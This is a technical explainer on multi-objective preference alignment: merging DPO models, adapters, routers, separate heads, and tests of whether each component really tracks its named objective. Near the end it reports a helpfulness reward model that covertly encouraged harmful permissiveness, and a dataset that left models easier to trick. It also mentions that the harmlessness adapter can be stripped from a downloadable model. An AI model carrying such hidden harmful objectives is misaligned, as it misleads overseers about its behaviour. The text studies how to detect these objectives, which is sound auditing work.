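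The models in MOD can differ in size as long as they share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined 13-billion-parameter DPO models with a 7-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The main drawback is that every model must process every token. Adapters on one base model need less memory, but the base model still has to run once with each adapter.

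### Merging separate models

A developer can avoid running several models by averaging their weights, as in DPO soups. *Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced the technique for models trained with reinforcement learning. The technique relies on an earlier finding that averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting point often produces a model that still works well.

For a single linear layer, such as the heads above, averaging parameters gives the same result as averaging outputs. Most of a language model isn't linear, so a soup of whole models isn't guaranteed to match the average of their outputs. Shi and colleagues prove that with the usual KL penalty, the parameters of the optimal model for a weighted reward need not be any average of the separate models' parameters. Soups can still do reasonably well in practice. For example, merging MODPO adapters for neighbouring objective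 weights came close to direct training in some cases.

Separate models seem to specialise more than heads do. *MPO* (2025) trained separate DPO models from Qwen2.5-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Each did well on its own objective and poorly on the others. *MPO* then combines the finished models, and leaving one out pushed some scores below the reference model's. These objectives conflict more than honesty and truthfulness do, so this isn't a controlled comparison with MAH-DPO. Shen and colleagues trained a separate DPO model for each UltraFeedback objective to make their model soup, but they report scores only for the mixture. Scores for the individual models would have shown how much specialisation the shared backbone prevents.

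### Adapters that the model mixes as it writes

Averaging uses the same mixture for every token. HoE, the method in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), lets the mixture depend on the text.

1. Take existing models that other people have trained for single objectives, and subtract the base model's parameters from each.
2. Compress each difference into a low-rank adapter.
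3. Merge the differences to make further adapters for particular mixtures, such as equal weights on helpfulness and humour.
4. Train small routers inside the network, which look at the hidden state and decide how much of each adapter to use.
5. For a user's weights, find the adapters and routers with the closest weights and combine them.

Suppose a user asks for weights of 5/9 on helpfulness, 3/9 on harmlessness and 1/9 on humour. HoE can produce these weights by giving 2/9 of the influence to a pure helpfulness component, 4/9 to an equal mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, and 3/9 to an equal mixture of all three.

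HoE trains its routers with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, focusing on whichever objective is doing worst. The single-objective models could still be trained with DPO, since HoE uses only their parameters. It needs no new preference labels, but it needs reward models to train the routers.

The adapters can be large. The paper recommends a rank of 256, which comes to about 640 million parameters per adapter when applied to all of Llama-2-7B's linear layers, nearly five times the size of that model's output head. Adding one merged adapter improved the front near its own weights but not far from them. The routers use few parameters and helped fill the gaps. HoE produced better fronts than soups and MOD in all the two-objective tests, as scored by reward models.

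HoE also produces a record of which adapter the model used for each token. In one example, a user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy make-up looks like a clown's. The helpfulness adapter has the most influence on the opening words, "Maybe you could say something", and the harmlessness and humour adapters have more influence on the compliment that follows. The example covers only one matrix in one layer, and the routers in other layers can select different adapters. It also includes an adapter merged from all three objectives, whose influence a developer can't attribute to any one of them.

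*Panacea* (2024) puts the objective weights inside a single adapter. An ordinary LoRA adapter adds a low-rank matrix to each of the model's weight matrices. Panacea writes that addition as

$$\Delta W=\sum_{j}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^{\top}+s\sum_{i}w_i\,p_iq_i^{\top}.$$

The first sum is the same for every user. In the second, each objective has one pair of vectors, $p_i$ and $q_i$, and the user's weight $w_i$ sets the strength of that pair. The numbers $\sigma_j$ and the scale $s$ are trainable and start at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Each training step draws a new weight vector and uses it to combine the objectives into one. The combined objective could be a weighted sum of DPO losses, but the adapter's design doesn't depend on DPO.

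This makes Panacea a conditioned model with a small slot for each objective. One slot across all of Llama-3.1-8B's linear layers would have about 2.6 million parameters, compared with 525 million for an output head. However, no slot learns only from its own objective's labels. A training step with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness updates both slots with the gradient of the combined loss. Behaviour that helps at every weighting can also end up in the shared part or in several slots, so we can't tell what a slot does from its name alone.

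| Method | Separate part for each objective | Use of DPO | Passes through a full model per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAH-DPO | Output head | Yes | One |
| DPO soup | Whole model or adapter, until merging | Yes | One |
| MOD | Whole model or adapter | Optional | One per objective |
| HoE | Adapter, plus some merged adapters | Optional for the source models; not for the routers | One |
| Panacea | One pair of vectors in each adapted matrix | Optional | One |

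### Removing a component

Removing a component shows how much a behaviour depends on it. If a developer deletes the engagement head from the mathematics model, the remaining accuracy head scores only 0.017 lower on engagement, so most of what the model learned about engagement is still there. The same would presumably apply to a flaw. If the harmlessness labels had taught the model to refuse harmless questions, deleting the harmlessness head might leave many of the refusals in place, because those labels also trained the backbone.

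An adapter on a frozen base model is easier to remove. If it was trained on harmlessness labels alone, switching it off removes everything the model learned from those labels. The developer can also retrain it without affecting the helpfulness adapter. This separation can be a weakness in a model that others can download, since anyone with the files can leave out the harmlessness adapter. The separation is lost once the developer merges the adapters and discards the originals.

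When each objective has its own head, the implicit rewards are more informative than the parameters. Multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in every head would leave the model's output the same, so the numbers in one head have no fixed meaning without the backbone. But a developer can compute each head's reward difference for a pair and compare it with the average over the heads. With differences of 1.5 and −1 on the drain pair, the average is 0.25 and each head departs from it by 1.25. If the heads gave 0.30 and 0.20, they would have the same average but would barely distinguish the objectives. Shen and colleagues scored only the text that the heads generated, so their results don't include this comparison.

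A developer who wants to keep the objectives separate could freeze the backbone and train only the heads. Each head would then learn only from its own objective's labels, and deleting it would remove everything it had learned. However, a head can only reweight tokens using information already in the hidden state. If the backbone doesn't represent the fact that two drain cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, the harmlessness head can't learn it.

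## Testing whether each component tracks its objective

A harmlessness head that learns only from harmlessness labels may still not have learned harmlessness. It could have learned to favour short answers, or the phrases that models use when they refuse. A model with such a head might still be called transparent, because people use the word for three different claims:

- **Control:** a user or developer can set the weight of each objective.
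- **Readable scores:** a developer can get a separate score for each objective on any response.
- **Faithful scores:** each score reflects the quality it is named after, and that quality drives the model's behaviour.

| Design | Control | Readable scores | Faithful scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate losses | Before training only | No | No separate score to test |
| MODPO | Before training only, with a new model for each weighting | From the margin reward models, and by subtraction for the remaining objective | Need testing: a reward model may be wrong, or the language model may not follow it |
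| MO-ODPO | At each request | Only from the reward models used in training | Need testing, for the same reasons |
| COS-DPO | At each request | Yes, by putting all the weight on one objective | Need testing at the weights people use |
| Separate heads | At each request | Yes, from each head | Need testing, because the heads share a backbone |
| Separate adapters or models | At each request, if the developer keeps them apart | Yes, from each one | Need testing, although each learns from one objective's labels |

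No design guarantees faithful scores. Of the five tests below, rewording the responses adapts a published experiment, and the other four follow from the mathematics of DPO and of the designs. The five tests are not an established protocol. Some published experiments come close to one of them, but none of those described above applied all five to the same design.

### Score the components on conflicting pairs

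The developer takes held-out pairs with labels for every objective and counts how often each component prefers the response that the label favours. The count should include only pairs on which two objectives disagree. Suppose helpfulness and honesty conflict on 20% of pairs, the labels contain no errors, and the honesty component has learned helpfulness instead. It will agree with the honesty labels on 0% of the conflicting pairs but on 80% of all pairs, so a count over all pairs could hide the problem.

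A component that agrees with one objective on a conflicting pair must disagree with the other, so one percentage per component is enough. With error-free labels, the results could look like this:

| Helpfulness component agrees with helpfulness labels | Honesty component agrees with helpfulness labels | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Each component ranks the pairs by its own objective |
| 100% | 100% | Both have learned helpfulness |
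| 0% | 100% | The two are the wrong way round |
| About 50% | About 50% | Both have learned a mixture, or something else |

Errors in real labels matter more here than in an ordinary accuracy test. If 20% of pairs truly conflict and 10% of the labels for each objective are wrong, independently of each other, nearly half of the pairs that appear to conflict don't. A perfect component would then score 76% on the apparent conflicts, and one that had learned the other objective would score 24%. Asking a second annotator to check only the pairs that appear to conflict would remove many of these errors cheaply.

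The test also needs enough conflicting pairs. If 20% of pairs conflict, 1,000 held-out pairs contain about 200 conflicts, and the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness conflict in 2.7% of pairs, so 1,000 pairs contain about 27 conflicts, and the standard error can be almost 10 points. At that rate, a developer would need about 7,400 pairs to find 200 conflicts.

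In the closest published experiment, Shen and colleagues trained heads on conflicting pairs and found partial specialisation, but they scored the text the heads generated rather than the heads' rewards.

### Repeat the test with new wording

A component may pass on held-out pairs that resemble its training data but fail when the wording changes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared DPO's implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which use a linear layer to turn the hidden state at the end of a response into a score. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

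| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another set of mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

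Implicit rewards did worse with new wording, but not with new subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, they beat explicit rewards on mathematics and code by almost 10 points. This qualifies the survey by Xiao and colleagues, which rates DPO's generalisation as weak without distinguishing new wording from new subjects. An earlier study, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found smaller losses, with accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most across five test sets that differed from the training data.

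Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how one training step on a response changes the reward of another, unseen response. With an explicit reward, the change depends on how similar the two responses' hidden states are, so training on a preferred response usually raises the reward of a paraphrase too. With an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the two responses share. If they share few, training on a preferred response can lower the reward of its paraphrase.

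They demonstrated this with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were marked as preferred for training, and four that disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. This is an extreme case, because the models were trained on only eight different responses, but 2% is worse than guessing and means that the preference had reversed.

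Freezing the backbone and training only the heads keeps the objectives well separated, but a result from Razin and colleagues suggests that it may make the heads generalise less well. They prove that if training changes only the output head and every response is one token long, an implicit reward ranks tokens that did not appear in training no better than chance. Real responses are longer, so the proof doesn't settle how well frozen-backbone heads would generalise.

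A developer can check whether a component relies on stock wording by paraphrasing both responses in each pair where the objectives conflict, then scoring them again. If a harmlessness component identifies refusals only by phrases such as "I can't help with that", its accuracy will drop. MODPO has an advantage for this test because its margin can come from an explicit reward model.

### Check that the rewards add up

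The next test compares the model's reward difference at intermediate weights with the differences when all the weight is on one objective. On the drain pair, a conditioned model trained towards the weighted reward should give a difference of 1.5 with all the weight on helpfulness, −1 with all the weight on harmlessness, and 0.5 with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness.

COS-DPO mixes losses, so it shouldn't pass this test exactly. As with loss weighting, its difference should match the weighted average of the probabilities, whereas mixing rewards gives the weighted average of the differences. The table shows both predictions for the drain pair and for a pair where A is much more harmful.

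| Weight on helpfulness | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences of 1.5 and −1, mixing rewards | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Differences of 1.5 and −1, mixing losses | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| Differences of 1.5 and −6, mixing rewards | −6.00 | −4.50 | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Differences of 1.5 and −6, mixing losses | −6.00 | −1.62 | −0.71 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 1.50 |

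On the drain pair, the two predictions are never much more than 0.1 apart, a gap that training noise could easily hide. Pairs with large differences in opposite directions are much more informative. If a COS-DPO model gives −0.03 on the second pair at near-equal settings of 0.6 and 0.4, its result is consistent with its loss. A result of −3 would indicate a problem, even though the model's preference for the safer response may be welcome.

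With MO-ODPO, the sizes of the differences mean little, because its labels record only which response scored higher. A developer can instead find the weight at which the model's preference switches. For the drain pair, this should happen at a helpfulness weight of 0.4 if the rewards are on the scale used here. A model that still prefers the dangerous response at 0.2 is not following the weighted reward.

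With separate heads, the expected total depends on how the model combines them. Shen and colleagues describe combining the heads' logits, but their formula averages the token probabilities. Suppose a single token decides between the only two options, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With $\beta=0.1$, head differences of 1.5 and −1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 0.5 if the model averages logits and 0.04 if it averages probabilities. It is worth checking which method the code uses before treating either total as a failure.

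A model can also pass this test without separate components. If it ignores the weights and gives 0.5 at every setting, the rewards add up perfectly. Scoring the conflicting pairs first would expose this.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept it rewards. This assumes a further condition, that the behaviours are statistically independent. If helpfulness and honesty labels both reward length, both components can contain the same length term, and their rewards will still sum to the total.

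*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether the parameter changes that DPO makes for different objectives can combine linearly. Small enough changes should, because each log-probability is then approximately linear in the parameters, so adding the parameter changes would also add the implicit rewards. Larger changes break the approximation, so a developer who merges adapters still has to measure the rewards of the merged model.

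### Remove or swap a component

A component can rank responses correctly and still have little effect on what the model writes. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model never wrote a correct route.

They also prove that a model can give every correct response a reward higher by $\delta$ than every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model wrote a correct response once in a billion attempts, the trained model might do so only once in 45,000.

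The developer therefore needs to change a component and see what happens to the text. How to do this depends on the design:

- **Separate heads or adapters:** give the harmlessness component no weight, or switch it off.
- **Conditioned models:** set the harmlessness weight to zero. This removes the instruction but not what the shared parameters learned from harmlessness labels.
- **MODPO:** replace the harmlessness reward model and train the language model again, because the margin affects it only during training.

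Independent evaluators should then score the new responses on every objective. Removing the harmlessness component should make the responses more harmful, and it may make them more helpful on prompts where the two objectives conflict. If the harmlessness score falls by 0.30 and the helpfulness score rises by 0.05, the component roughly tracks its objective. If both fall by 0.10, the component was probably contributing to general quality. If neither changes, the model either doesn't use the component or has learned the same behaviour elsewhere.

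To make the result easier to interpret, the developer can swap in a placebo, which is another harmlessness component trained on the same pairs with the labels shuffled so that they no longer relate to harm. If replacing the real component with a placebo changes the responses no more than replacing one placebo with another, there is no evidence that the real component had any effect.

Tsoi and Dönmez's sign flip was a successful swap of this kind for verbosity, since it changed response length in the intended direction. Verbosity is easy to test because anyone can count words. To test harmlessness, the developer needs an evaluator that did not supply the training labels. Otherwise, the swap may show only that the component learned to score well with its own reward model.

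### Control for length

Response length can affect a component's reward in two ways. The labels may favour longer responses, as GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback appear to. The implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, so length can change it directly. With $\beta=0.1$ and an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token, 200 extra tokens add 0.2 to the reward, even if they contain nothing useful.

The developer can test for this by splitting the held-out pairs by whether the preferred response is the longer or the shorter one. Suppose it is longer in 65% of the pairs. A component that only rewards length will score 65% overall, slightly above the implicit rewards' accuracy on UltraFeedback in the table above. But it will score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%. A component that tracks the objective regardless of length should score about the same on both groups.

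The test on conflicting pairs should also be repeated on pairs whose responses are similar in length. Otherwise, if helpfulness labels tend to favour longer responses and honesty labels shorter ones, two components that measure only length, in opposite directions, could pass.

A stricter version is to retrain the component with length taken out of its reward. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as subtracting a score $s_u$ for an unwanted quality $u$, which gives $r'=r-\lambda s_u$, and compare it with a length-control loss that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. If $s_u$ is the length and $\Delta L$ is how much longer the preferred response is, the loss on a pair becomes

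$$-\log\sigma\big(d_\theta+\lambda\,\Delta L\big).$$

This has the same form as MODPO's loss, with length as a negatively weighted margin objective. At the start of training, with $\lambda=0.005$ per word, a preferred response that is 100 words longer makes the sigmoid's argument 0.5. Because length already explains part of the label, the pair's gradient is about a quarter smaller than in ordinary DPO. It is about a quarter larger if the preferred response is 100 words shorter. A component that loses most of its accuracy on length-matched pairs after this retraining probably relied on little besides length.

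Bhalla and colleagues tested this approach and three alternatives on traits they had deliberately added to the training data, such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. Rewriting the responses for 5% of prompts was enough to teach Llama-3.1-8B each trait. Subtracting a score for the trait greatly reduced it, as did shifting the model's hidden states towards the trait during training or adding a prompt that asked for it. Removing individual tokens from the training data worked less well for traits that affect a whole response. Length is that kind of trait, so deleting a few wordy phrases is unlikely to remove its influence.

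### What DPO changes inside a model

If DPO stored each objective in its own part of the network, a developer could inspect a component directly. *MetaSteer* (2026) provides some reason to hope for a simple structure. When a model chooses between two tokens, the difference in their log-probabilities is a linear function of the final hidden state $h$:

$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=h\cdot(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}),$$

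where $e_{y^+}$ and $e_{y^-}$ are the two tokens' vectors in the output head. For small changes, DPO then approximately shifts the hidden state in one direction. If helpfulness and harmlessness had directions of their own, a developer could compare them and subtract one of them.

However, this describes one choice between two tokens, and a dataset contains many. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tested a single fixed direction on Gemma-2-2B-it, calculated as the average difference between preferred and rejected responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback samples. It concludes that a fixed direction can't represent preferences that depend so much on context. The paper used SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, but the argument about context would also apply to DPO.

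Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared what six training methods change inside three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish preferred from rejected responses using only the hidden states. DPO made the responses harder to distinguish in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, whereas KTO and GRPO, two other training methods, made them easier to distinguish. The researchers also matched each model's features before and after training. They associate DPO's effect with a rotation of features that both versions share, and suggest that it interferes with preferences the model had already learned.

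The models' behaviour changed much less. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, DPO raised Llama-3.2's average score from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen3's from 7.35 to 7.39. So a developer who monitors harmlessness with a probe should retrain it after DPO and not assume that a drop in its accuracy means the model has become more harmful.

Sinha and colleagues' results don't show whether separate objectives occupy separate features, because they trained on overall preferences. The effects also varied between models, so a finding about one model's harmlessness adapter may not hold for another's. A probe shows only what a classifier can read from the hidden states, and the removal test is needed to check whether the model uses that information.

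### Finding objectives after training

All five tests start from a list of objectives, so they can show that a component has failed but may not show what it learned instead. Obj-Disco, a method that Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, works without such a list, using the training reward and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

1. Compare responses to the same prompts across the checkpoints, concentrating on prompts where the objectives found so far explain the reward badly.
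2. Ask a language model to describe the changes as possible objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity".
3. Have a language model score the responses on each candidate, and select the one that most improves a prediction of the reward.
4. Keep it only if several judge models score it consistently and its average score follows a regular trend over training.
5. Repeat, then fit a weight for each objective.

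To check the objectives they had found, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on them and measured how much of the original reward it earned. It consistently earned over 90% as much as a model trained on the original reward. But this percentage overstates the effect of training, because it includes reward the model could earn before training. If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.8 after training on the original reward, a method that changed nothing would score 75%. The descriptions of the objectives could also be wrong despite a high percentage, since many sets of objectives can add up to nearly the same reward.

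A harder test used a reward model for helpfulness that also encouraged some harmful behaviour. Obj-Disco found a harmful objective in 58.8% of 34 runs. A simpler method that filters a list of candidates found one in 20.6%, and a method that asks a language model for all the objectives at once never did. Using a fixed list of 15 objectives revealed one in 44.1%, which was not significantly worse than Obj-Disco. If runs are independent, three runs of Obj-Disco would find a harmful objective at least once about 93% of the time, so it makes sense to run it several times.

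Repeated runs can contradict each other. In one run, the objectives included "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (weight 0.08). In another run with the same reward model, they included "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" (weight 0.03). Both weights are small, so either objective could be close to noise. A developer who saw only the second run would draw the wrong conclusion about safety.

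People also found the descriptions hard to match to the model's behaviour. Given example responses and four possible objectives, they chose the right objective 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were random. In another study, people picked which of four alternative models gave responses most similar to those of the original trained model. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time and the next best 27.1% of the time. Both results are better than chance, but low enough that a description could easily be wrong.

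Chen and colleagues tested the method with reinforcement learning and, in a smaller case study, supervised fine-tuning. The method needs an explicit reward, so a developer using DPO would have to use the finished model's implicit reward, which is sensitive to wording. It also needs saved checkpoints and many calls to judge models, whose biases can affect both the objectives and their weights.

A built-in component covers only an objective that someone named in advance, but Obj-Disco can find one that nobody thought of. In the run that found permissiveness about illegal acts, it also gave "increase response length and verbosity" a weight of 0.27. A model with components for helpfulness and harmlessness would have had no separate component for that objective. Bhalla and colleagues look for unnamed objectives earlier, by comparing the concepts in preferred and rejected responses before any preference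 training. They found signs of weaker safeguards in Dolci, a public preference dataset, and models were easier to trick into harmful answers after training on it.

A developer could combine the two approaches by starting Obj-Disco's list of objectives with the built-in components, since Obj-Disco already looks for whatever its current list fails to explain. If the components predict a difference of 0.5 on the drain pair and the model gives 0.7, the remaining 0.2 is unexplained. The developer would then take the pairs with the largest unexplained differences, show them to the language model that proposes new objectives, and also read them by hand.
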